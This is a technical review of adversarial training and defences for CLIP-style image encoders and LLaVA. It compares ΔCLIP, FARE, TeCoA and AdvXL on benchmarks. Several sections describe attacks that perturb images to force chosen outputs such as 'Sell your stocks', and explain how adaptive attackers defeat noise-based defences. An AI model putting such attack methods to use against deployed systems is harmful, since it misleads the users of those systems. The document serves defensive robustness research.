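AdvXL's record-setting networks are ImageNet classifiers because their last training stages used ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead built a robust replacement for CLIP, called ΔCLIP (delta CLIP), in *Double Visual Defense*. Two of them, Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura, had also worked on the CIFAR-10 scaling study at Lawrence Livermore.

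Take a batch of n images x₁ to xₙ with captions t₁ to tₙ. With φ for the image encoder and ψ for the text encoder, the score for image i and caption j is

sᵢⱼ = cos(φ(xᵢ + δᵢ), ψ(tⱼ)) / τ

where δᵢ is the perturbation of image i, and τ is a number that training also adjusts. A smaller τ exaggerates the differences between scores. Averaged over the batch, the adversarial contrastive loss is

min_φ max_δ −(1/n) · Σᵢ [ log( e^{sᵢᵢ} / Σₖ e^{sᵢₖ} ) + log( e^{sᵢᵢ} / Σₖ e^{sₖᵢ} ) ]

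The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image i, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption i. PGD searches for perturbations within the budget that make both probabilities small, and training updates the image encoder to make them large again.

Suppose a batch has only two captions and τ is 0.05. If a dog picture has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, the right caption gets a probability of 88%. An attack that changes these similarities to 0.24 and 0.26 lowers the probability to 40%. TeCoA's loss is similar to the first fraction, but its wrong answers always come from the same 1,000 class names. Because ΔCLIP uses the other captions in each batch instead, its encoder has to resist attacks across a much wider range of meanings.

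Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the text encoder on clean data first and then froze it. They mixed the original web captions of DataComp-1B with an equal share of machine-written ones, and added a second loss for generating captions, which helped both clean and robust performance in early experiments. The training had three stages:

| Stage | Image width | PGD steps | Budget | Training samples | Approximate share of compute |
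|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 52% |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 28% |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 20% |

The last column is an estimate of compute, found by multiplying samples by patches per image and by the number of attack steps plus one. By the same estimate, using the third stage's settings throughout would have taken about nine times as much compute.

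The whole run took about a week on 256 of Google's AI chips (a TPU v4-512 pod), or roughly 1,800 chip-days. That is far more compute than FARE needs, but other developers can reuse the finished encoder.

### Zero-shot results against TeCoA and FARE

Wang, Xie and colleagues compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 by running two 100-step APGD attacks from AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each dataset. The CLIP column shows OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, which scored zero under attack on every dataset.

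| Dataset | CLIP, clean | TeCoA-4, clean | FARE-4, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA-4, 4/255 | FARE-4, 4/255 | ΔCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 74.9 | 70.8 | 74.8 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 19.8 | 23.7 | 46.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 21.6 |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4 | 37.8 | 63.8 | 91.7 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 88.0 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 | 11.8 | 22.0 | 40.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 30.4 |
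| Flowers | 78.2 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 77.0 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 27.2 | 68.0 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP's 60.0% on ImageNet is about level with Swin-L's 59.6%, although Swin-L was trained on ImageNet's labels and ΔCLIP was not. However, Swin-L's test used more images than ΔCLIP's and included all four attacks in AutoAttack. Small samples can also shift a result by several points. For example, Reznik and colleagues list what appears to be the same Swin-L network at 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

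ΔCLIP's advantage is largest on datasets other than ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, which tests recognition of exact car models, ΔCLIP lost only 3.7 points under attack and scored almost seven times as high as FARE-4. Part of that lead probably comes from the training data. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION-400M without adversarial training, scored 89.6% on clean car pictures, while OpenAI's encoder of the same size scored 77.9%. Some web datasets are better than others for learning to recognize car models, and FARE could only preserve the abilities that OpenAI's encoder already had.

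Similar reasoning applies to ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs on which ΔCLIP looks weak next to OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP scored 46.5%, close to ΔCLIP's 46.1%, so the gap with OpenAI's CLIP may have little to do with the attacks used in training. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give good results on this set. ΔCLIP still scored about twice as high as FARE-4 on clean ImageNet-A images.

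ΔCLIP clearly fails on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes. Its clean accuracy is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's CLIP, and under attack it scores 5.0%, worse than both fine-tuned encoders and worse than guessing. The training data alone can't easily explain this, since OpenCLIP also learned from web images and scored 62.3% on clean EuroSAT images. All the robust encoders did badly on EuroSAT, which suggests that adversarial training itself is part of the cause. One possible reason is that some kinds of land differ mainly in fine texture and colour, which small pixel changes can easily disturb.

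### Is the comparison fair?

ΔCLIP has several advantages over TeCoA and FARE besides starting adversarial training early. Its image encoder, ViT-H/14, has about twice as many parameters as their ViT-L/14. It takes images of 336×336 pixels instead of 224×224, which is 2.25 times as many pixels. Its adversarial training used about a thousand times as many different images, and the last stage used twice the budget.

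AdvXL's experiments give a rough idea of how much model size and resolution matter. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points of robust accuracy when the data were varied enough, and testing the ConvNeXt network at 320 pixels added 1.7 points at 4/255. These gains total about 4 points, while ΔCLIP leads TeCoA-4 by 17.5 points on ImageNet and FARE-4 by 24.6. AdvXL measured its gains on ImageNet classifiers, so they may not apply exactly to zero-shot encoders, but they would have to be several times larger to match ΔCLIP's lead.

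In June 2026, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE-4 at 336 pixels and compared it with a ViT-L/14 of the same size and resolution that had gone through web-scale adversarial pretraining. Inside LLaVA, the adversarially pretrained encoder's average caption score was about three times FARE-4's under the strongest attack at 8/255. This rules out size and resolution as the main explanation for the gap, though the training data still differed.

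Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE to a ViT-H/14, the same size as ΔCLIP, but tested it on ImageNet at 2/255, so the result can't be compared with ΔCLIP's at 4/255. A smaller ΔCLIP, *delta clip l14 224* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), is available for download and has the same size and resolution as the TeCoA and FARE encoders, but its release page gives no robustness figures.

Wang, Xie and colleagues also suspect that the narrow fine-tuning data make an encoder overfit to ImageNet. The results fit this, but they don't show whether the attacks have to begin at the start of training. A developer could test that by running FARE on a billion web images. If the resulting encoder matched ΔCLIP, the variety of the data would matter more than an early start.

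Malik and colleagues also tested how well robust encoders fit CLIP's embedding space before connecting them to a language model. They trained a single linear layer to convert each encoder's features into CLIP's embeddings, then used CLIP's class sentences to classify images attacked at 1/255. Two AdvXL networks did well on a range of datasets, even after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Classifiers trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures did much worse. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to training on images with captions, but the AdvXL networks were also larger and had seen far more data.

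### More data without attacks

CLIP was trained on a large dataset but scores zero under attack, so a large dataset alone does not make an encoder robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, to test how much data helps against masks, colour shifts and other visible changes.

Each tenfold increase in training images lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 points on average. But models trained on more images also tended to have more parameters (the correlation was 0.59). In a fit that included both factors, ten times as many images lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5 points.

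Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, at 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training data would predict. The models also differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of careful selection.

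The study also fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers on pictures covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. The fine-tuned classifiers could handle new mask shapes but not new colours. As with ImageNet fine-tuning in TeCoA and FARE, the protection did not extend far beyond the training examples.

The 2025 study found that data had a weak effect, but it mostly compared models trained in the ordinary way, and its attacks used no gradients. AdvXL attacked every training image, so the two results don't contradict each other.

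### Robust encoders in 2026

Several methods from 2026 use fine-tuning again, which far more research groups can afford. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) bases its adversarial fine-tuning on CLIP's original training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean gain in robust accuracy of 6.4% over FARE on 14 datasets. Its tests used a small CLIP model and mainly a perturbation budget of 1/255.

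*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a TeCoA encoder with a FARE encoder. In one comparison, the combination averaged 25.6% accuracy under attack on 13 zero-shot datasets, compared with 24.0% for PMG-AFT. With ImageNet included, the combination, TeCoA and two of TeCoA's variants were within half a point of one another. These differences are small compared with the gap between FARE and ΔCLIP.

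AdvXL and ΔCLIP came from a university and a US national laboratory. Research credits from Google and Amazon paid for part of ΔCLIP's computing, according to the project page for *Double Visual Defense*. Neither paper mentions a leading AI company that trains its own image encoders this way, though a company could do this without publishing it.

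## LLaVA built on robust encoders: how much protection carries over

A developer can put FARE into LLaVA without retraining anything, because FARE's embeddings stay close to CLIP's. The embeddings of encoders trained on attacked images from the start don't match CLIP's, so developers have to train the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, and they usually retrain the language model at the same time. Two groups did this in 2025 and 2026 and attacked the resulting systems. Much of the encoders' robustness carried over to captions and answers, although strong attacks at 8/255 still cut LLaVA's caption quality by between a third and more than half.

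### Attacking the answer

These attacks use the same loss as the OpenFlamingo experiments, the negative sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, but compute it on the correct answer instead of the attacker's caption. An untargeted attack raises this loss, which developers lower when they train LLaVA. Suppose the correct caption has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, so the loss is −ln(0.36), or 1.02. If a perturbation cuts the second probability to 0.1, the loss rises to 3.10 and the model will probably write a different word there, which then influences every later word.

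Adversarial training of the whole system puts the same loss into the min-max objective of the 2017 MIT experiments, with a sentence in place of a class label. The training attack selects pixel changes by how much they damage the answer, rather than by how far they move the embedding in any direction, as FARE's does. This training takes much more compute than FARE because each PGD step runs forwards and backwards through the language model as well as the encoder.

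### ΔLLaVA and Δ²LLaVA

Wang, Xie and colleagues built ΔLLaVA by running the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 training with their ΔCLIP encoder. For Δ²LLaVA, they also attacked the images during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions. They trained Δ²LLaVA-4 against three PGD steps at 4/255 and Δ²LLaVA-8 against five steps at 8/255. To save compute, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They kept training the encoder at one-twentieth of the base learning rate, whereas the original recipe freezes it. Training Δ²LLaVA-8 took about a day and a half on 32 graphics cards.

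The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and the percentage of correct answers for the other two datasets. The attack is the two-step procedure from the FARE paper, run on 500 random images from each dataset. The clean scores use all available images.

| System | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | TextVQA, 8/255 |
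|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA-4 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 | 26.2 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 17.7 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 19.4 |
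| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 22.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Under attack at 8/255, ΔLLaVA's caption score is 2.5 times that of LLaVA with FARE-4, before any adversarial training of the language model. Attacking the images during instruction tuning at 4/255 adds only two or three points at that budget. Tuning at 8/255 helps more with questions, raising VQAv2 accuracy by 11.3 points, but it lowers the caption score on clean images by 11.5 points.

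In a separate test with both encoders taking 336 × 336 pixel images, ΔLLaVA scored 45.1% on TextVQA and LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 46.1%. Nearly matching the ordinary model on clean images is unusual for a robust system. ΔLLaVA appears to read text in clean pictures better than ordinary LLaVA in this table because the table compares ΔCLIP at 336 pixels with CLIP at 224. FARE and TeCoA also use 224 pixels, which puts them at a disadvantage on clean images. LLaVA with either of these encoders missed two red traffic lights in one picture, and Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the lower resolution may be the reason.

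### Forcing a chosen sentence at 16/255

For targeted attacks, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested each of the six target sentences from the FARE paper on ten images, with 5,000 APGD steps per image. People judged whether each output contained the target sentence. The table also gives the outputs' caption score, because a system that avoids the target sentence is still useless if it describes the wrong scene.

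| System | Success, 4/255 | Success, 8/255 | Success, 16/255 | CIDEr, 4/255 | CIDEr, 8/255 | CIDEr, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA-4 | 0% | 0% | 26.7% | 65.2 | 54.5 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA with FARE-4 | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% | 80.4 | 57.9 | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 0% | 1.7% | 55.0% | 121.1 | 103.5 | 18.3 |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% | 113.3 | 91.3 | 41.2 |
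| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 107.8 | 94.5 | 37.0 |

At 4/255 and 8/255, the robust systems differ mainly in what they output instead of the attacker's target. ΔLLaVA still described the pictures well at 8/255, with a caption score nearly twice that of FARE-4. TeCoA-4 looks safer than FARE-4 at 16/255, but Wang, Xie and colleagues suspect that its outputs depend less on the picture in the first place.

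A robust encoder alone gave limited protection at the larger budget of 16/255, where ΔLLaVA produced the target sentence in 55.0% of attacks, not much below the 65.0% for FARE-4. With adversarial instruction tuning added, Δ²LLaVA-8 produced it in only 3.3%. That is two successes in 60 attempts, though a second table in the paper lists three, or 5%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be above 10% under either count. Success also varied by target sentence. At this budget, ΔLLaVA never produced the email command or the false claim about vaccines, but it told the user to sell their stocks in every attack that targeted that sentence.

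When Wang, Xie and colleagues attacked Δ²LLaVA at 16/255 to make it output "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing.", parts of that text seemed to appear in the perturbed image. This was unexpected because the attack only adjusts pixel values to make the target tokens more probable. Something similar may have happened when LLaVA with FARE-4 was attacked at 8/255 and described a photograph of a parked motorcycle as showing "a Sellwood sign".

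As with the robust image classifiers, the attack probably has to use features that people also recognise. For an encoder trained on captions, these include written words, so the pixel attack turns into a typographic attack. A person might notice it, and a text screen might catch it, but adversarial training on small pixel changes doesn't teach the system to ignore writing. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest also training on images with misleading text, but they haven't tried this.

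### A linear test for choosing encoders

Training a full LLaVA for every candidate encoder takes a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues used their linear layer between each robust encoder and CLIP to predict which ones would work. With φ_r for the robust encoder, φ_c for CLIP's and W for the layer's matrix, they lower

1 − cos( φ_c(x), W · φ_r(x) )

averaged over a batch of images. (The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses squared distance instead of cosine.) After six passes over the training images, they measure zero-shot accuracy under attack with W · φ_r(x) in place of CLIP's embedding.

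The matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the numbers in an embedding, but it can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. If an encoder gives two breeds of dog the same features, no choice of W will separate them. LLaVA's connector, a small network, serves a similar purpose. If a plain matrix can recover CLIP's embeddings, the connector can probably give the language model the information it needs.

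The test favoured two AdvXL networks over four networks trained only on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images. Malik and colleagues then built LLaVA on both AdvXL networks and on one of the other four, a ViT-B/16, and the results matched the prediction. This is weak evidence that the test predicts results in LLaVA, because it comes from only three encoders, in two groups that also differ greatly in size and training data. They didn't run the test on FARE or on the encoders that later did best in LLaVA. Ranking ten or more encoders by the test and by their results in LLaVA would show whether the test can separate encoders that perform similarly.

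### The encoders compared at 8/255

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with each encoder in the usual two stages, using LoRA for the language model. They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at 336 pixels to match the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5. They ran two attacks. The weaker takes 100 APGD steps in low-precision arithmetic against one reference caption or answer, and the stronger is the two-step procedure from the FARE paper.

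The caption figures below are averages over COCO and Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs. The question figures are averages over VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) and VizWiz (questions from visually impaired people about their own photographs).

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255, weaker attack | Captions, 8/255, stronger attack | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255, stronger attack |
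|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL, ViT-H | 82.9 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is a ViT-L/14, like the CLIP and FARE encoders in the table. It kept 43% of its clean caption score under the stronger attack, compared with 15% for FARE-4. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, had an average caption score of 100.0 on clean images, level with ordinary CLIP, and 44.2 under the same attack.

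Malik and colleagues describe the two AdvXLCLIP encoders as "pretrained-only variants of AdvXL", meaning networks from the method of Wang, Li and colleagues, taken after training on attacked web images with captions and before the final training on ImageNet. The name AdvXLCLIP doesn't appear in the earlier papers on AdvXL and ΔCLIP, and Malik and colleagues say the weights are public but don't name the files. They may be the ΔCLIP encoders, which come from an overlapping team and are available in the same two sizes. The larger is on Hugging Face as *delta_clip_h14_336*. The smaller one released by Wang, Xie and colleagues is for 224-pixel images, which fits less well with a comparison at 336 pixels.

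This uncertainty affects one of the study's best comparisons. AdvXL's ViT-H and AdvXLCLIP-H have the same design, but only the first had the extra ImageNet training. With the first, LLaVA scored 32.9 when captioning attacked images, against 44.2 with AdvXLCLIP-H. On clean images from TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, it answered 21.0% of questions correctly, against 42.3%. If both encoders started from the same pretrained network, a short period of training on 1,000 object classes roughly halved LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy. If AdvXLCLIP-H is really ΔCLIP, other differences in the training recipes explain some of the gap. Either way, the AdvXL networks that set the ImageNet records are not the best ones to use in LLaVA.

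Malik and colleagues conclude from the ViT-B/16 result that robustness learned from images alone doesn't carry over. But as in the linear test, the difference could come from size and the amount of data. The system also scored poorly on clean images, so it had less performance to lose. Under the stronger attack it kept 13% of its clean caption score, almost the same share as FARE-4. To separate the effect of captions from that of scale, someone would have to train a large encoder on a billion attacked images without captions.

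AdPO, which Liu and colleagues trained with preference optimisation, improved on FARE in these tests too, but under the stronger attack its scores were much closer to FARE's than to AdvXLCLIP-L's. Malik and colleagues attribute this gap to the requirement that FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO stay compatible with CLIP's original embeddings. But all three also train only on ImageNet, so narrow data could also explain the gap.

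### Why one robust encoder can't protect another

LLaVA can take features from two encoders at once. Malik and colleagues paired ordinary CLIP with a robust encoder and found that the less robust of the two determines the level of protection. Under the weaker attack at 4/255, LLaVA scored 12.4 on COCO with CLIP, 93.2 with AdvXL's ViT-g and 18.1 with both. On clean images, the pair did almost as well as CLIP alone. The language model had learned to use both sets of features, so corrupting one set was enough to spoil the caption.

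The success of transfer attacks also depends mostly on the encoder. The systems in this test all used the same language model, yet images perturbed at 8/255 to mislead LLaVA with CLIP barely affected LLaVA with AdvXL's ViT-g, whose COCO score fell from 110.4 to 109.8. Transfer was stronger between related encoders, but much more so in one direction. Perturbations computed on FARE-4 at 8/255 lowered the score with ordinary CLIP from 126.5 to 44.9, while those computed on CLIP lowered the score with FARE-4 only from about 117 to 114. FARE starts from CLIP's weights, so a perturbation strong enough to mislead the robust version often misleads the original too.

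### Training the whole model on attacked images

Training the whole system against the attack makes results worse when the encoder is ordinary CLIP. When Malik and colleagues attacked the images during instruction tuning, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average accuracy on questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. The COCO caption score under the weaker attack, at 4/255, fell from 12.9 to 4.1. They report averages of zero for both tasks under the stronger attack, at 8/255.

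The likely reason is that they kept the encoder frozen and trained only the connector and the language model. Suppose a small perturbation can give a photograph of a dog the features of a cat, or a photograph of a cat the features of a dog. The language model then receives cat features with the caption "a dog" and dog features with the caption "a cat". It can't learn these pairings and still describe clean pictures correctly. The easiest way to lower the loss is to rely less on the picture and write captions that would suit almost any photograph.

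Measurements of the features fit this account. When LLaVA used ordinary CLIP, the features of the attacked and clean versions of an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 after the connector. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, the average was about 0.95, so the language model still receives most of the right information and can be trained to tolerate the remaining distortion.

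Freezing the encoder can't be the whole explanation. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning, and with ordinary CLIP they still got "a completely crashed model". But their encoder learned slowly and instruction tuning is short, so it may not be long enough to make a fragile encoder robust while the language model is learning from it.

On AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training gave modest gains at 8/255:

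| | Ordinary LLaVA training | Adversarial instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, clean | 96.1 | 92.1 |
| Captions, weaker attack | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Captions, stronger attack | 41.6 | 43.5 |
| Questions, clean | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Questions, weaker attack | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Questions, stronger attack | 25.9% | 30.2% |

The 4.3-point gain on questions is more convincing than the 1.9-point gain on captions, because accuracy rose by about two to five points on each of the four question datasets, while caption scores on Flickr30k rose by less than one point. Attacking the images in the first training stage as well, when only the connector learns, brought no clear benefit. The number of PGD steps made little difference, though three did slightly better than one or five.

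The two studies reach different conclusions about whether to update the encoder during this stage. Malik and colleagues found that updating it lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, and they recommend freezing a robust encoder. Wang, Xie and colleagues updated theirs and saw gains at both training budgets. The learning rate may explain the difference, since a rate of one-twentieth changes the encoder much less. Wang, Xie and colleagues also got their largest gain from training at 8/255, the budget used in the test, whereas Malik and colleagues trained only at 4/255. Δ²LLaVA-4, also trained at 4/255, gained only 3.4 points on COCO and 2.8 on VQAv2 at 8/255.

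### Hallucinations, fog and harmful output

Robust encoders also change how LLaVA behaves on images that nobody has attacked. The F1 score on POPE falls when a system reports absent objects or misses real ones. In the tests by Wang, Xie and colleagues, LLaVA averaged 85.9 with ordinary CLIP, 77.8 with FARE-4 and 75.0 with TeCoA-4, while ΔLLaVA scored 84.8 and Δ²LLaVA-8 scored 83.0. Malik and colleagues found nearly the same pattern with all encoders at 336 pixels:

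| System | POPE, mean F1 |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.4 |
| FARE-4 | 77.1 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 74.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 83.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial instruction tuning | 84.8 |

Matching the image size didn't help FARE, so low resolution can't be the main cause of its hallucinations. Adversarial instruction tuning slightly raised the score in one study and slightly lowered it in the other.

The robust encoders handled fog and low contrast worse than ordinary CLIP did. Malik and colleagues damaged COCO photographs in 15 ways at five levels of severity, then measured how much of the caption score was lost between the mildest level and the worst. For fog, the loss was 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE-4. For reduced contrast, it was 31% with CLIP and about 94% with both others. AdvXLCLIP-L did about as well as CLIP on random noise and better on JPEG compression, where it lost 3%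 against CLIP's 11%.

The difference may come from the size and shape of the change. Noise and compression mostly alter pixels by small amounts in a fine pattern, similar to the perturbations used in training. Fog changes large areas by far more than 4/255 and weakens the strong contrasts that a robust encoder may depend on. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives an example of the loss in which the caption for a kitchen photograph changed from "a kitchen with a white refrigerator and a window" to "a room with a window and a sink" as the photograph became more damaged. For a system that works outdoors, such as a camera on a vehicle, this weakness could matter more often than an attack would.

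Robust encoders also reduced harmful output. Given images perturbed at 16/255 and about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, LLaVA produced such text 573 times with CLIP, 274 times with FARE-4, and 196 times with AdvXLCLIP-L after adversarial instruction tuning.

### Why FARE's score changes from paper to paper

FARE-4 has now been through several independent tests on COCO at 4/255, with very different results.

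| Test | Image width | Attack | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE's developers, 2024 | 224 pixels | Stronger | 102.4 | 40.9 |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025 | 224 pixels | Stronger | 106.8 | 52.8 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026, LoRA | 336 pixels | Weaker | 108.7 | 67.2 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026, full fine-tuning | 336 pixels | Weaker | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, 2026, full fine-tuning | 336 pixels | Stronger | 117.3 | 35.1 |

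Attack strength affects the score most. The last two rows use the same encoder, image size and kind of training, but the stronger attack lowers the score by another 26 points. Under the weaker attack, full fine-tuning, which updates all the language model's weights, scored six points lower than LoRA.

The top two rows use the same attack procedure and image size but different random samples of 500 photographs. Wang, Xie and colleagues warn that, because of the samples, their figures can't be compared with earlier ones. But a 12-point gap is large for sampling alone, and both papers report 30.5% on VQAv2, so differences in software or settings may have contributed. The effect of image size is unknown because nobody has varied it separately. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change but also gives the encoder more detail.

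Comparisons are therefore safe only within one study. Web-scale robust encoders keep a clear advantage in such comparisons. On COCO at 8/255 under the stronger attack, ΔLLaVA scored 2.5 times as high as LLaVA with FARE-4, and AdvXLCLIP-L scored 3.0 times as high in the other group's tests. Sim-CLIP's reported advantage over FARE on COCO at 4/255 did not appear in tests by Malik and colleagues, who measured 60.7 for Sim-CLIP-4 and 67.2 for FARE-4 with their weaker attack. At 8/255, Sim-CLIP-4 was ahead of FARE-4 on two of the four question datasets and behind on both caption datasets.

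Targeted attacks on FARE also gave conflicting results. Wang, Xie and colleagues succeeded once in 60 attempts at 8/255, whereas Malik and colleagues report that most of their attacks succeeded at that budget. Malik's group ran 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used the retrained 336-pixel encoder, with three target sentences on 25 images.

Both studies attacked only 500 images per task and worked almost entirely with LLaVA-1.5. The 2026 tests used language models with 7 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues also tried OpenFlamingo, where AdvXLCLIP-L beat CLIP and FARE on every task, but they averaged the clean and attacked scores together, so the results don't show how much of the gain was robustness. When the picture contained written words, a larger language model with the same encoder recovered much of the lost accuracy. Neither group tested whether a larger model would also help with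 perturbed pixels.

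## Random noise at inference and the guarantees it can give

Unlike adversarial training, adding random noise to each image just before the encoder receives it leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, and it takes less computation. An attack tunes its perturbation to exact pixel values, so randomly changing those values may make the attack fail.

### Noise in front of an ordinary LLaVA

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, adding random uniform or Gaussian noise to every image at inference. Under attack, captioning and question-answering scores rose from near zero to levels comparable with those of systems built on robust encoders. Performance on clean images hardly changed.

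The attacker in this test had LLaVA's weights and knew that noise would be added, but not its exact values. To allow for the noise, the attack averaged its loss over several noisy copies of the image, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018 to break a defence that resized images at random.

Noise appears to have helped by bringing the features of attacked images closer to those of clean ones. As the noise grew stronger, the average cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Malik and colleagues argue that a clean photograph lies in a broad region of the embedding space that CLIP learned well, so moderate noise moves it only a little. In their account, the attack pushes the image into a fragile region, where noise moves the features much further and partly back towards the clean ones. In their most robust system, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could do little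 to raise it.

Earlier researchers had reported gains from changing the text prompt, for example by warning LLaVA that the image might be perturbed, but they used a weaker attack. Under a stronger one, these changes barely helped the ordinary model.

### Why an informed attacker can get past the noise

Malik and colleagues say that the gains from noise do not hold against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, and they recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know what happens at inference. They don't explain the failure in detail, but the linear model from the first section suggests a reason. There, a perturbation that lines up with the weights moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size, so even noise ten times as strong is far too weak to cancel it.

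If noise protects LLaVA, it must be because the network isn't linear and the usual attack finds perturbations that work only at very specific pixel values. Other perturbations may work on nearly all noisy copies of an image, and an attacker can search for them by averaging the gradient over many copies.

The search takes a lot of computation because each noisy copy gives a different gradient, and the random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many copies. With LLaVA, every copy needs a forward and a backward pass through the language model. An attack that averages over too few copies can fail for lack of computing power, so the scores Malik and colleagues measured are an upper limit on the protection.

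### Test-time defences for CLIP

Noise alone gives much less protection to CLIP as a zero-shot classifier. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise of up to 4/255 to attacked images from 16 datasets. Average accuracy was 3.9% when the attack's budget was 1/255 and 0.06% when it was 4/255.

Researchers found that small noise moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean image's, which they call "false stability". Only stronger noise moves the attacked image's embedding disproportionately far. This is compatible with the LLaVA results if the noise in those experiments was strong enough.

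Their defence, test-time counterattack, uses false stability as a warning sign:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and measure how far the embedding moves.
2. If it moves by at least 20% of its length, treat the image as clean and stop.
3. Otherwise, run a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from where it started, changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.

The counterattack needs no label, but nothing steers the embedding towards the right class. Two steps raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%. At 4/255, five steps raised it from 0.09% to 20.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 59.7% to 34.0%.

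These attacks did not take the defence into account. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker could include the counterattack in the gradient calculation, but they give no results for such an attack. Su and Balogh (2025) ran adaptive attacks on the method in *ATAC*. At 4/255, the method's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

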